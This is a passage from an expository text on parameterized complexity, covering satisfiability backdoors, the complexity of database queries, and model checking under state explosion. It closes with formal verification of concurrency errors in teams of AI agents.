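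The checker does not have to trust the generator about the width, and the decomposition does not have to be optimal, because unnecessary width slows checking but cannot change the answer. These running times assume that the graph is written out in full rather than described by a circuit, which can be exponentially smaller than the graph.

### Backdoors to tree-like formulas

The incidence graph of a formula has a vertex for each variable and each clause, with an edge between a variable and each clause it occurs in. If this graph has bounded treewidth, deciding satisfiability takes linear time. A formula with large treewidth can still become easy to solve once a few of its variables are assigned values.

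Suppose we arrange 10,000 variables in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns and add one more variable, z. For horizontal neighbours x and y, the formula has the clause (z or x or y), and for vertical neighbours it has (not z or x or y). The incidence graph contains a large grid, so its treewidth is at least 100. But setting z to true satisfies all the horizontal clauses and leaves only separate columns, while setting it to false leaves only separate rows, so the remaining formula has treewidth 1 in both cases.

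The set containing only z is a strong backdoor, meaning that every way of setting its variables leaves an easy formula. Given a strong backdoor of k variables, we can decide satisfiability by solving 2^k easy formulas. A weak backdoor needs only one setting that leaves an easy, satisfiable formula.

In 2013, Serge Gaspers and Stefan Szeider gave an FPT algorithm that finds strong backdoors approximately. If a backdoor of size k to formulas of treewidth t exists, the algorithm finds one with at most 2^k variables. For k = 5, that could mean 32 variables with about four billion settings, instead of 5 variables with 32 settings. Whether an FPT algorithm could find the smaller backdoor remained open for more than a decade, even for t = 1, where the remaining incidence graph must have no cycles.

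Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, found such an algorithm for t = 1. Its running time is 2^(2^O(k)) times the length of the formula. An earlier hardness proof that seemed to rule this out relied on clauses that contain both a variable and its negation. Such clauses are always true, so solvers delete them. Bilyk and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest strong backdoor is W[1]-hard for every fixed t ≥ 2, even if each clause has at most three literals.

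The double exponential is probably unavoidable. Bilyk and colleagues show that reducing it to 2^(2^o(k)) would give a 2^o(n/log n)-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which is faster than needed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The other result of autumn 2026 concerns weak backdoors, which are W[2]-hard to find in general. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear-time algorithm for fixed k and t on formulas that do not contain a pattern called a semi-ladder. A semi-ladder is a list of variables and an equally long list of clauses, in which each variable is missing from the clause at its own position but occurs in all later ones. Formulas with short clauses cannot contain a long semi-ladder, because its last clause would have to contain nearly all the variables in the list. The condition applies separately to variables that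 occur with and without "not". Without this distinction, the problem is W[2]-hard again.

Weak backdoors help with finding solutions but add little to checking, since a satisfying assignment is already easy to check as proof of a "yes" answer. A strong backdoor also lets a checker confirm a "no". For k = 5, the checker tries all 32 settings of the backdoor variables, tests each remaining formula for cycles and solves it. The generator may have needed double-exponential time to find the backdoor, but the checker's work grows only as 2^k times the length of the formula.

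## Database queries: a short question about a large object

Courcelle's theorem makes questions easy to answer by restricting the large object, the graph. People who run a database can rarely restrict their data this way. But a query is usually only a few lines of text, while the tables may hold billions of rows. Database theorists have therefore looked for features of the query that limit the computation needed, whatever the tables contain.

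### Data complexity and combined complexity

In 1982 Moshe Vardi distinguished two ways to measure the resources needed to evaluate a query. In data complexity, the query is fixed and only the database grows. In combined complexity, both grow.

The two measures give very different results for first-order queries, which are built from "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every" and form the core of SQL. The simplest way to evaluate such a query is to nest one loop per variable. With v variables and n values in the database, this takes about n^v steps, which is polynomial in n when v is fixed. The program only has to store its current position in each loop. Data complexity is lower still. A circuit can replace each "there is" with a large OR gate over all values and each "for every" with a large AND gate, so its depth depends only on the query.

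The combined complexity of first-order queries is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time. It includes all of NP. One of its hardest problems is to decide whether a statement such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…" holds when each variable is either true or false. Such a statement is a first-order query on a database with two values. If it has 100 variables, the nested loops can run through 2^100 combinations, even though the database fits on one line. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, observe that combined complexity is typically one exponential higher than data complexity.

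Conjunctive queries are simpler because they use only "and" and "there is". An example is "Which people work in a team that has a project in Oslo?" Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that evaluating conjunctive queries is NP-complete in combined complexity. Evaluation is in NP because a certificate can give a value for each variable, and the checker can then look up one row for each mention of a table in the query.

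Evaluating conjunctive queries is NP-hard because three-colouring a graph is a special case. The database is a table of the six ordered pairs of different colours. The query has one variable per vertex and uses the table once per edge. For the Moser spindle from the previous section, the query uses the six-row table 11 times, and the answer is no because the spindle can't be coloured with three colours. Like the PSPACE proof, this one uses a long query and a trivial database, whereas in practice the query is usually short and the database large.

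### A query that asks for a clique

Data complexity misleads in the other direction. Suppose a table called Knows lists all pairs of acquaintances in a social network, in both orders. This conjunctive query asks for four people who all know one another:

Knows(a,b) ∧ Knows(a,c) ∧ Knows(a,d) ∧ Knows(b,c) ∧ Knows(b,d) ∧ Knows(c,d)

In database terms, this is a join of six copies of the table, because it combines rows that agree on their shared variables. For a group of k people, the query joins k(k−1)/2 copies.

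In a network of 1,000 people, nested loops take 10^9 steps for k = 3, or one second at a billion steps a second. For k = 5 they take 10^15 steps, or about twelve days, and for k = 6 they take 32 years. From k = 3 to k = 6, the query grows only from three copies to 15. These queries all have the same very low data complexity, because fixing the query makes k a constant.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proposed making query size the parameter. Data complexity treats query size as a constant, which hides an impractically large exponent. Combined complexity allows the query to be as large as the database, so it reflects difficulties that short queries never cause. The question is then whether evaluation is FPT. *Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths* (Bringmann and Gorbachev, 2026) cites an analysis of real query logs in which most queries were small, which gives some empirical support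 for assuming that queries are short.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that conjunctive queries are W[1]-complete by this measure. The clique query proves hardness, since its size depends only on k. To show membership in W[1], we can turn any conjunctive query into a search for a clique. For each mention of a table, we make a vertex for every row that matches it, and we join two vertices if they belong to different mentions and agree on every variable they share. A query that mentions three tables of 10,000 rows each becomes a graph with at most 30,000 vertices, and the query has an answer exactly when the graph contains a triangle.

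Queries in more expressive languages are harder to evaluate. First-order queries, for example, can express Dominating Set, which is W[2]-complete. The journal version, *On the Complexity of Database Queries* (1999), concludes that the query size is "inherently in the exponent", and that the evidence gets stronger as the language becomes more expressive. This evidence depends on conjectures such as FPT ≠ W[1], which, even if true, does not settle how fast the exponent must grow.

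### Yannakakis's algorithm on three tables

The clique query is difficult because every variable is tied to every other. Many queries people write have a looser pattern. For example, suppose we want every combination of a person, their team, one of the team's projects and the project's city:

Works(person, team) ∧ Builds(team, project) ∧ Located(project, city)

This query is acyclic, which means we can arrange its tables in a tree so that the tables containing any given variable form a connected part. Here the tree is a path with Works at the top, Builds in the middle and Located at the bottom. Tree decompositions impose the same connectedness condition on vertices and bags.

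Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm for acyclic queries in 1981, a decade before the founding papers of parameterized complexity. It goes up the tree and deletes every row that has no matching row in the table below, then goes down the tree and deletes every row that has no match in the table above.

| Table | At the start | After going up | After going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | (Ana, red), (Ben, red), (Cho, blue) | (Ana, red), (Ben, red) | (Ana, red), (Ben, red) |
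| Builds | (red, bridge), (blue, tunnel), (grey, bridge) | (red, bridge), (grey, bridge) | (red, bridge) |
| Located | (bridge, Oslo), (dam, Rome) | (bridge, Oslo), (dam, Rome) | (bridge, Oslo) |

On the way up, the algorithm deletes the blue team's row from Builds because no row of Located contains the tunnel, and then deletes Cho's row from Works because the blue team's row is gone. Some rows of Works remain, so we already know that the query has an answer. On the way down, the algorithm deletes the grey team, which employs nobody, and then the dam, which no remaining team is building. Every remaining row now belongs to at least one answer. Joining the tables gives the two answers, one for Ana and one for Ben, without producing any partial combination that can't be extended to an answer.

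Without these deletions, a join can produce a huge number of useless partial combinations. Suppose 10,000 people all work in one team with 10,000 projects, none of which appears in Located. Joining Works and Builds first produces 100 million rows, all of them useless. Yannakakis's algorithm avoids this by emptying Builds in its first step. In general, it takes time proportional to the size of the query times the size of the data, plus the number of answers, so the query size no longer appears in the exponent.

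The deletions are not enough if the pattern contains a cycle. Consider the query R(x,y) ∧ S(y,z) ∧ T(z,x), where each table contains only the rows (0,1) and (1,0). Every row has a match in each of the other tables, so the deletions remove nothing. Yet the query has no answer, because x, y and z would all have to differ and there are only two values.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also studied acyclic queries that compare variables that do not share a table. Evaluation is still FPT if these comparisons only require variables to differ. The k-Path problem has this form because a chain of k − 1 edge tables is acyclic and the only other condition is that all k vertices are different. Colour-coding works here for the same reason as before.

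Comparisons with "<" make the problem W[1]-hard again, because a pair of them can express equality. If we store each whole number v as the two numbers 2v and 2v + 1, then v = w exactly when 2v < 2w + 1 and 2w < 2v + 1. We can therefore write the clique query so that no two copies of the edge table share a variable, and use comparisons to enforce the equalities that shared variables would have expressed. The pattern of tables is then trivially acyclic, but the query still tests for a clique.

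### Hypertree width and Grohe's theorem

Georg Gottlob, Nicola Leone and Francesco Scarcello introduced hypertree width to measure how far a query is from being acyclic. We arrange bags of variables in a tree, as in a tree decomposition, so that some bag contains all the variables of each table. For each bag, we also choose a set of the query's tables that together contain all its variables. The width is the largest number of tables chosen for any bag, and the width of the query is the smallest that any arrangement achieves. (The full definition adds a technical condition, which makes it possible to find an arrangement of any fixed width in polynomial time.)

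Acyclic queries are exactly those of width 1. For a query of width w on tables of N rows, we can join the chosen tables for each bag, which gives at most N^w rows per bag, and then run Yannakakis's algorithm on the bags. A ring of four tables, R(x,y), S(y,z), T(z,u) and U(u,x), has width 2 because the bags {x,y,z} and {z,u,x} need two tables each. The query for a clique of ten has width 5 because one bag must contain all ten variables and each table covers only two.

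Treewidth, by contrast, counts variables. To apply it to a query, we draw an edge between any two variables that share a table. A query on a single 20-column table therefore has treewidth 19, although evaluating it only requires reading that table. If the number of columns per table is bounded, however, a class of queries has bounded hypertree width exactly when it has bounded treewidth.

Grohe's theorem covers this case of a fixed number of columns, for any class of queries that a program can list. If the queries have bounded treewidth once their redundant parts are removed, an algorithm can evaluate all queries in the class in polynomial time. If that treewidth is unbounded, then unless FPT = W[1], evaluation isn't even FPT with query size as the parameter, so allowing FPT time instead of polynomial time doesn't make any further class of this kind tractable.

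Removing redundancy from a query can greatly reduce its treewidth. Suppose we query a graph for a 10-by-10 grid of vertices, with 180 edges, but allow vertices to repeat. Any edge in the graph satisfies the query, because we can colour the grid like a chessboard and map the black vertices to one end of the edge and the white vertices to the other. The query has treewidth 10 as written, but it is equivalent to checking whether the graph has an edge.

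The hardness half uses Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theorem that a graph of large treewidth can be turned into a large grid by deleting and contracting edges. A k-by-k grid of variables can express the search for a clique of size k. The variable in row i and column j holds a pair of vertices. Neighbouring variables in a row must have the same first vertex, and neighbouring variables in a column must have the same second vertex. The two vertices in a pair must be equal on the diagonal and adjacent everywhere else. Each row then represents one vertex of the clique, and the grid tests whether every pair of these vertices is adjacent.

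For patterns of treewidth k, the standard algorithm takes n^O(k) steps. Marx (2010) proved in *Can You Beat Treewidth?* that no class of patterns with unbounded treewidth allows an exponent of o(k/log k), unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. That bound lost its support in October 2026, but Grohe's theorem still rules out a constant exponent for such classes because it assumes only FPT ≠ W[1].

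### Choosing a decomposition after seeing the data

When tables can have any number of columns, bounded hypertree width is sufficient for polynomial time but not necessary. Fractional hypertree width improves on it by counting fractions of tables. In the triangle query, giving each table a weight of ½ covers every variable with a total weight of 1. The weights add up to 1.5, so by a general theorem the query has at most N^1.5 answers when each table has N rows. For 10,000 rows, that is 1 million, compared with the 100 million suggested by width 2.

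The ring of four tables still has fractional hypertree width 2, but Bringmann and Gorbachev explain how an algorithm can find its answers in about N^1.5 steps, plus the number of answers, by using different decompositions for different parts of the data. A value is heavy if it occurs in more than √N rows of some table. If neither y nor u is heavy, we use the bags {x,y,z} and {z,u,x}. Each row (x,y) of R then extends to at most √N values of z, so the first bag has at most N^1.5 rows, and the same argument bounds the second. If y or u is heavy, we use the bags {y,z,u} and {u,x,y}. Each variable has at most 2√N heavy values, so we can combine each one with every row of the table that contains the bag's other two variables. For N = 10,000, all these bags together have at most ten million rows, whereas a single decomposition can need 100 million rows for one bag.

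Submodular width extends this idea to all queries. Marx (2009), in *Tractable hypergraph properties for constraint satisfaction and conjunctive queries*, introduced it for constraint satisfaction, which is the same problem as evaluating a conjunctive query. The definition considers functions h that assign a number to each set of variables. We can think of N^h as the number of combinations of values that occur for that set. The value of h is 0 for the empty set and at most 1 for the variables of any table. Adding a variable to a set never lowers h, and raises it by at most as much as adding the same variable to a smaller set inside it. For each h, we choose the tree decomposition that makes the largest value of h on any bag as small as possible. The submodular width is the maximum of these minimized values over all h. It is never larger than the fractional hypertree width, which requires the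 same decomposition for every h.

Marx proved that evaluation is FPT for every class of patterns with bounded submodular width. The algorithms that achieve the best exponents are complicated, but they may be unnecessary for short queries. If every table has two columns and the query has at most seven variables, Bringmann and Gorbachev show that an elementary algorithm achieves the same exponent using only the number of times each value occurs in the input tables. The smallest pattern for which their method does not achieve that exponent has eight variables.

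### The lower bound for submodular width after October 2026

Marx also proved a converse, that evaluation is not FPT for any class of patterns with unbounded submodular width unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. The proof simulates 3-SAT formulas with queries of large submodular width, so an FPT algorithm for the queries would solve 3-SAT with an exponent smaller than n by a factor that grows without limit. The hypothesis rules out such a saving, but the new 3-SAT algorithms already achieve one. Assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead doesn't restore the result, for the same reason that it doesn't restore the bound for Clique.

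If the tables have a bounded number of columns, Grohe's argument still gives the lower bound under FPT ≠ W[1]. If the number of columns is unbounded, no published proof appears to derive the bound from another assumption. The k×k Clique Hypothesis is a natural candidate because it restores the f(k)·n^o(k) bound for Clique, but a proof based on it would have to embed cliques in the queries where Marx embedded formulas. Without such a proof, Marx's algorithm remains valid, but the claim that it covers every tractable class is a conjecture when the number of columns is unbounded.

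Some individual patterns have independent supporting evidence. Fan, Koutris and Zhao measured how efficiently a given query can encode the search for a clique, which turns conjectures about cliques into lower bounds for that query. For cycles and several other families, the bound equals the submodular width. It applies to all algorithms that list every answer, and to algorithms that find one answer without fast matrix multiplication. For a pattern called the boat, however, the clique argument excludes only exponents below 17/9 (about 1.89), while the submodular width is 2. Bringmann and Gorbachev report that two other conjectures had closed this gap for listing, but that both have recently been refuted. They still know of no pattern for which an algorithm without fast matrix multiplication achieves an exponent below the submodular width.

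### Short specifications with expensive words

Checking a large piece of work against a short specification is like evaluating a query on a database. Suppose an AI system has produced a company's accounts for a year, and the rule is that nobody may both approve and pay the same invoice. A violation is an answer to the query Approved(person, invoice) ∧ Paid(person, invoice). Two rows are enough to prove a violation. No short list of rows can prove that there are none, but because the query is acyclic, the checker can confirm this in time proportional to the length of the accounts.

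The checker also doesn't have to trust the generator about the parameter, because the number of tables and the width of the pattern are properties of the specification, which the checker wrote or can at least read in full. For a more complicated rule, the generator could supply a decomposition for the checker to verify, as with treewidth.

The comparison fails when a specification is short only because its words stand for concepts that are hard to compute. Suppose Core(p) means that p belongs to a group of ten people who all know one another. The query Lives(p, Oslo) ∧ Core(p) appears to be acyclic, with two tables, but replacing Core with its definition gives 46 mentions of tables and hypertree width 5. A specification's definitions therefore have to be expanded before its size and width are measured. A program can do this expansion as long as the definitions are themselves queries.

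Many useful concepts have no such expansion. The rule that every delivery route in a table must be the shortest tour of its stops mentions only one table, but checking a single row means solving the travelling salesman problem. The rule "No program in this table ever crashes" is just as short, but no algorithm can decide it for programs in general. The theorems about queries assume that a checker can test each basic statement by looking up a row. Specifications of how a running system behaves over time break this assumption because they refer to the system's possible states, which nobody has listed in a table.

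## Systems of many components: state explosion

Model checking represents a system as a graph, with a vertex for each state and an arrow for each possible step. A run is an endless path through this graph from a starting state, and the task is to check whether every run satisfies a given formula about the system's behaviour over time. Engineers use model checking for processor designs, communication protocols and multithreaded programs, where an error may appear only under rare timing.

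### Short formulas, large graphs

The formulas are written in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". For example, G(request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply.

In 1985 Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli showed how to check an LTL formula φ on a graph S in time proportional to |S|·2^|φ|. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. For G(request → F reply), the automaton needs only two states. It starts in the first, and at any request it can either stay there or move to the second, where it can remain only while no reply appears. The algorithm runs the automaton and the system together and searches for a reachable loop that stays in the second state. For a general formula, the automaton may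 need about 2^|φ| states, because its states must record which parts of the formula must still come true.

For a formula of length 10 and a graph with a million states, this takes about 10^9 steps, or about one second at a billion steps per second. Lichtenstein and Pnueli considered the exponential factor acceptable because, in practice, formulas are short and systems are large. Model checking is FPT with formula length as the parameter, whereas evaluating database queries is probably not FPT with query length as the parameter.

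Branching-time logics describe the choices available at each state, as in "from every state, the system can return to its starting state". For one such logic, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives an algorithm whose running time is linear in both the formula and the graph.

### Two processes and a lock

Suppose two processes share a printer, and a lock is meant to keep them from using it at the same time. Each process is idle, waiting or printing. An idle process can start waiting at any time. A waiting process can start printing if the lock is free, and takes the lock in the same step. A process that finishes printing frees the lock and becomes idle. One process moves at a time.

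Two processes with three states each and a lock with two states have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combined states, but the system can reach only eight of them from its initial state.

| Process 1, process 2 | Lock | If process 1 moves | If process 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, idle | free | waiting, idle | idle, waiting |
| waiting, idle | free | printing, idle | waiting, waiting |
| idle, waiting | free | waiting, waiting | idle, printing |
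| waiting, waiting | free | printing, waiting | waiting, printing |
| printing, idle | taken | idle, idle | printing, waiting |
| printing, waiting | taken | idle, waiting | cannot move |
| idle, printing | taken | waiting, printing | idle, idle |
| waiting, printing | taken | cannot move | waiting, idle |

The formula G ¬(printing₁ ∧ printing₂) holds, because no reachable state has both processes printing. The formula G(waiting₁ → F printing₁) fails. From "waiting, idle", process 2 can start waiting, print and become idle again, which returns the system to the same state. If this loop repeats forever, process 1 never prints. A model checker reports the loop as a counterexample.

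Whether the loop is a real error depends on the scheduler. Process 1 could have moved in two of the loop's three states. If the scheduler guarantees that a process with infinitely many chances to move eventually moves, the loop cannot go on forever. Clarke and colleagues also showed how to build such fairness assumptions into their algorithm.

Now suppose that testing the lock and taking it are separate steps. A waiting process that finds the lock free becomes "cleared", and a cleared process takes the lock and starts printing. The number of reachable states rises from 8 to 22, and in one of them both processes are printing. The system can reach that state in six steps. Process 1 starts waiting and becomes cleared. Process 2 starts waiting, becomes cleared and starts printing. Process 1 then starts printing too, because it tested the lock before process 2 took it.

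### When the system comes as components

The argument that formulas are short and graphs large assumes that we can write the graph down. In practice, people describe a system as a set of components, as we did with the two processes and the lock. A description of ten components with ten states each lists only 100 states, but the components have 10^10 joint states. Twenty such components have 10^20, far too many to visit one by one. This growth, called the state explosion problem, makes an algorithm that is linear in the size of the graph exponential in the size of the description.

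Checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete in the size of the description. Polynomial memory is enough because a search can guess a run while storing only the current joint state, which takes twenty digits for twenty components. A classical theorem turns such guessing into an ordinary algorithm with little extra memory. When logical formulas describe the possible steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for the simple LTL formula G p, "p is always true", as de Haan and Szeider (2016) point out in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Symbolic Model Checking of Temporal Logics*.

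### The number of components as the parameter

The number of components is usually much smaller than the full description, so it is a natural choice for k. With k components of at most n states each, there are at most n^k joint states, which puts most model-checking problems in XP. In *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) found that, under standard conjectures, none of the problems they studied is FPT. For problems that include a formula, they made its length part of the parameter too.

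| Question about k components | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the system reach a given joint state? | AW[SAT]-hard |
| Does some run satisfy an LTL formula? | AW[SAT]-hard |
| Does some run satisfy a formula built only from facts, "next" and "or"? | W[1]-complete |
| Does a state satisfy a formula about all or some of its next steps, and theirs? | AW[1]-complete |
| Does a state satisfy a formula of the μ-calculus, which allows recursive definitions? | XP-complete |
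| Can two systems match each other's moves at every step? | XP-complete |

AW[SAT] contains every level of the W-hierarchy (W[1], W[2] and so on). The XP-complete problems have no FPT algorithm, even if the conjectures are false, because FPT and XP are known to differ. None of these results uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The proof for reachability starts from a Turing machine that may use only k tape squares but can run for any number of steps. Demri and colleagues translate the machine into k + 2 components. Each of the first k components stores the symbol on one square, and the other two store the machine's internal state and the position of its head.

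The components move together on shared labels, each of which names a rule of the machine and a head position. For example, under one rule, a machine that is in state 7 and reads "a" writes "b", moves right and enters state 9. If the head is on square 3, the component for square 3 changes from "a" to "b", the state component from 7 to 9, and the head component from 3 to 4. The components for the other squares stay as they are. If any component is not in the required condition, none of them can use that label.

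The system can therefore reach an accepting state exactly when the machine can. A machine with 10 squares, 100 symbols and 50 states becomes 12 components with 5 × 10^22 joint states. The new parameter, the number of components, is k + 2, and the description grows at most in proportion to k·n² for a machine of size n, so this is a valid parameterized reduction. In the other direction, a machine can simulate k components by storing the state of each on one tape square. Reachability is therefore equivalent to the question of whether a machine with k squares can reach an accepting state. The equivalence still holds if only two components move at a time, if there are only two labels, or if every component is deterministic.

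The short-run problem, which is only W[1]-complete, limits the machine to k steps, whereas a limit on memory allows far longer runs. Twenty components with ten positions each can act as the wheels of a mileage counter, which reaches all nines only after 10^20 − 1 steps. Even if a generator correctly determines that a system can fail, the run that demonstrates the failure may be too long for a checker to replay.

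### Many small threads

The opposite restriction, to many components of constant size, can help. Malkis's *Reachability in Parallel Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads* proves that reachability can be decided in time polynomial in the number of threads if each thread's own memory and the shared memory have constant size. Researchers often say that the explosion in the number of threads is unavoidable, and Malkis calls several literal readings of that claim "embarrassingly wrong".

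The reason is easiest to see when all processes run the same code. If 100 processes use the printer lock and each is idle, waiting or printing, their states can combine in 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, ways. But the processes are interchangeable, so we only need to know how many are in each state, and there are 5,151 ways to split 100 processes into three groups. The number of splits grows as a power of the number of processes, and the exponent depends on how many local states each process has. With 50 local states instead of three, there are about 10^40 splits.

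Reachability remains PSPACE-hard even when every component is small and communicates only with its neighbours, because a row of such components can act as a Turing machine's tape. A row has treewidth 1, so small treewidth of the communication network does not make the problem easy either. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi found in *Treewidth in Verification* (2005) that small treewidth of the graph of joint states does help, but that there is little reason to expect it in real systems. For example, two independent counters already produce a grid, which has large treewidth. Small treewidth of the communication network is realistic, because engineers have to lay out circuits on a flat chip, but the paper calls its computational advantages "rather meager".

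### Tree-like graphs described by circuits

Even if the graph of joint states is tree-like, an algorithm may not be able to use this structure when it is given only a compact description of the graph. Courcelle's theorem gives a running time linear in the size of the graph, which doesn't help if the graph has 2^50 vertices. One compact description is a circuit that takes the numbers of two vertices and outputs whether there is an edge between them.

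Suppose we have a formula with 50 variables and make two vertices for each of its 2^50 assignments. We join the two if the assignment satisfies the formula. A small circuit can describe this graph, because it only has to compare two assignments and evaluate the formula. The graph consists of isolated vertices and separate edges, so its treewidth is at most 1. But it has an edge exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether it has one is the same problem as deciding satisfiability.

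This applies to many other questions. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, and researchers have recently proved a similar theorem for graphs described by circuits. It covers properties expressible in monadic second-order logic, the logic used in Courcelle's theorem, on graphs of bounded clique-width, a wider family than graphs of bounded treewidth. If such a property holds for infinitely many graphs in such a family and fails for infinitely many others in it, deciding the property from a circuit is NP-hard or coNP-hard.

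*Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions* (Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot, 2026) extends this theorem to graphs with several kinds of arrow and to graphs with a promise, such as that every state has exactly one successor. That promise holds for deterministic systems of components, whose graphs are almost trees. The promise must remain true when we place two graphs side by side; otherwise, the problem can be easy. For example, if we know that a graph has either every possible edge or none, we can find out which by evaluating the circuit on one pair of vertices.

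The theorem probably does not extend far beyond bounded clique-width. Geniet and colleagues construct a first-order property that holds for infinitely many planar graphs with at most four neighbours per vertex and fails for infinitely many others. If deciding this property for graphs described by circuits were NP-hard or coNP-hard, satisfiability would have a polynomial-time algorithm for a large set of input sizes.

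### Decision diagrams: regular sets of states

Model checkers still handle many real systems, because those systems have structure that the hard cases lack. One way to exploit this structure is to store sets of states in compressed form. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a flowchart that tests the bits of a state one at a time, ends in "yes" or "no", and merges identical parts. Suppose 100 bits record which of 100 processes are printing. To describe the states in which at most one process prints, the diagram only has to track whether a 1 has already appeared, so it needs about 200 nodes, although there are 2^100 combinations of bits.

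The relevant parameter is the number of different situations the diagram must distinguish after reading only some of the bits, which depends on the order in which it reads them. A diagram that tests whether two 50-bit registers are equal needs about 150 nodes if it reads matching bits together. If it reads the whole of one register first, it must distinguish all 2^50 values of that register.

A better data structure would not remove this limit. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* shows that, under standard complexity assumptions, no data structure with a quick membership test can represent the set of valid starting states in polynomial size for every system and formula. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi prove that formulas of bounded treewidth have polynomial-size BDDs, but this guarantee no longer holds when the model checker computes which states can come next.

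### Partial-order reduction: independent steps

Two steps are independent if neither enables nor blocks the other and they lead to the same joint state in either order. For example, when two idle processes start waiting for the printer, the resulting joint state is the same whichever moves first. Partial-order reduction explores only one of the orders, as long as the formula has the same truth value for both.

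Suppose ten processes each take ten private steps. Exploring every order visits 11^10, or about 26 billion, joint states, while exploring a single order visits 101. If every step reads and writes the same variable, no steps are independent, so the method saves nothing. The savings therefore depend on how many pairs of steps interfere.

### Bounded model checking: shallow errors

Bounded model checking searches for an error within d steps. It makes d + 1 copies of the variables that describe a state, writes a formula requiring that each copy follow from the one before and that the last be an error, and gives the formula to a satisfiability solver. The faulty printer lock needs five bits per state, so for d = 6 the formula has 7 × 5 = 35 variables for the states. A solution gives the sequence of states that leads to the error, which a checker can confirm by replaying the six steps.

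If the solver finds no solution, there is no error within d steps. This proves the system correct only if every reachable state can be reached within d steps. Setting d to the length of the longest path that never repeats a state is always enough, but for the mileage counter that length is extremely large.

De Haan and Szeider studied when LTL model checking can be fully translated to satisfiability in FPT time, with formula length as the parameter. Even if the longest path without repetition is only polynomial in the description's size, they showed that, under standard assumptions, the only fragment they considered that allows such a translation is the one with neither "next" nor "until".

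### Context-bounded analysis: few switches between threads

A run can be long and still switch between threads only a few times. The error in the faulty lock needs just two switches: process 1 pauses after testing the lock, process 2 runs until it prints, and process 1 resumes. Context-bounded analysis covers every run with at most a given number of switches and sets no limit on how long each thread runs in between.

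Chini, Kolberg and colleagues (2016), in *On the Complexity of Bounded Context Switching*, point to numerous experiments in which synchronisation bugs showed up within a few context switches. They also note that bounding the number of switches lowers the complexity from PSPACE to NP for programs with Boolean variables. Parameterising by the number of switches is not enough for an FPT algorithm, since the problem is W[1]-complete even when the number of threads is added to the parameter.

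The problem becomes FPT once the parameter includes m, the number of values the shared memory can hold. The algorithm of Chini and colleagues tries every sequence of values the memory could hold at the switches. For each sequence, it tests whether the threads can divide up the stretches between switches. With s switches, this takes about m^s·2^s steps, up to a polynomial factor. For the printer lock, m = 2 and s = 2 give a factor of 16. If the threads shared one 32-bit number instead, the factor would be about 7 × 10^19. The method therefore suits threads that communicate through a few flags.

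Chini and colleagues also showed that the exponent s could not fall below about s/log s, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so that bound has lost its support. The W[1]-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning: narrow interfaces

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint graph. It checks each component separately, replacing the others with a short description of how they may behave. Suppose 100 processes use the original printer lock, in which testing and taking the lock are a single step. When checking one process, we track only whether another process holds the lock. We assume that the others take the lock only when it is free and release it only when they hold it.

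Under this assumption, one process and the summary of the other 99 have only five reachable combinations, whereas the full system has about 6 × 10^31 reachable states. None of the five has the process printing while another has the lock. We must also check that the process keeps the rule we assumed for the others. The argument is not circular, because the first violation would have to come from some process at a moment when all of them had kept the rule so far, and the check excludes that.

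The parameter here is the size of the summary. If a component's behaviour depends on the exact states of many others, the summary may be as large as the joint graph. Finding a suitable summary can also be difficult, but a generator can supply one. A wrong summary makes one of the checks fail, so the checker doesn't have to assume the summary is correct.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents that share files or a database are also a system of components, and they can make the same kind of error as the faulty lock. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the flight for the old date. A language model may take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, so there is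 much more time for such a change than between two instructions of an ordinary program.

Khan used a model checker called TLC to produce counterexamples for four kinds of error, including an agent's reliance on a tool that is no longer available, actions that take effect in the wrong order, and the error described above. The systems had two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. Checking such small systems can show that an error can happen, but not that a larger team is free of it, so Khan also wrote machine-checked proofs about the programs that coordinate the agents. Khan also reproduced a real case in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, in which one update silently overwrote another, and proved that a fix works.

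Preventing these errors by making agents lock the data they use increased token use by a factor of up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. Checking for conflicts just before writing added less, about 8 percent on one workload. In Khan's model, an agent's output depends only on what it has read, but deployed agents often give different outputs for the same input.

Other work has mostly avoided checking separate agents against one another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a verifier for teams of robots that works on a single combined automaton. Another tool, AgentVerify, places a language model inside one finite-state machine and lets it choose any permitted step, so the check covers whatever the model might do, but only for that one machine.

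The survey also covers harder questions, such as whether some agents can force an outcome whatever the others do. These questions can be written in a logic called ATL. If every agent sees the full state, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the joint graph. But language-model agents do not see each other's internal reasoning, so they have only partial information. When agents have partial information and remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide such questions in general.

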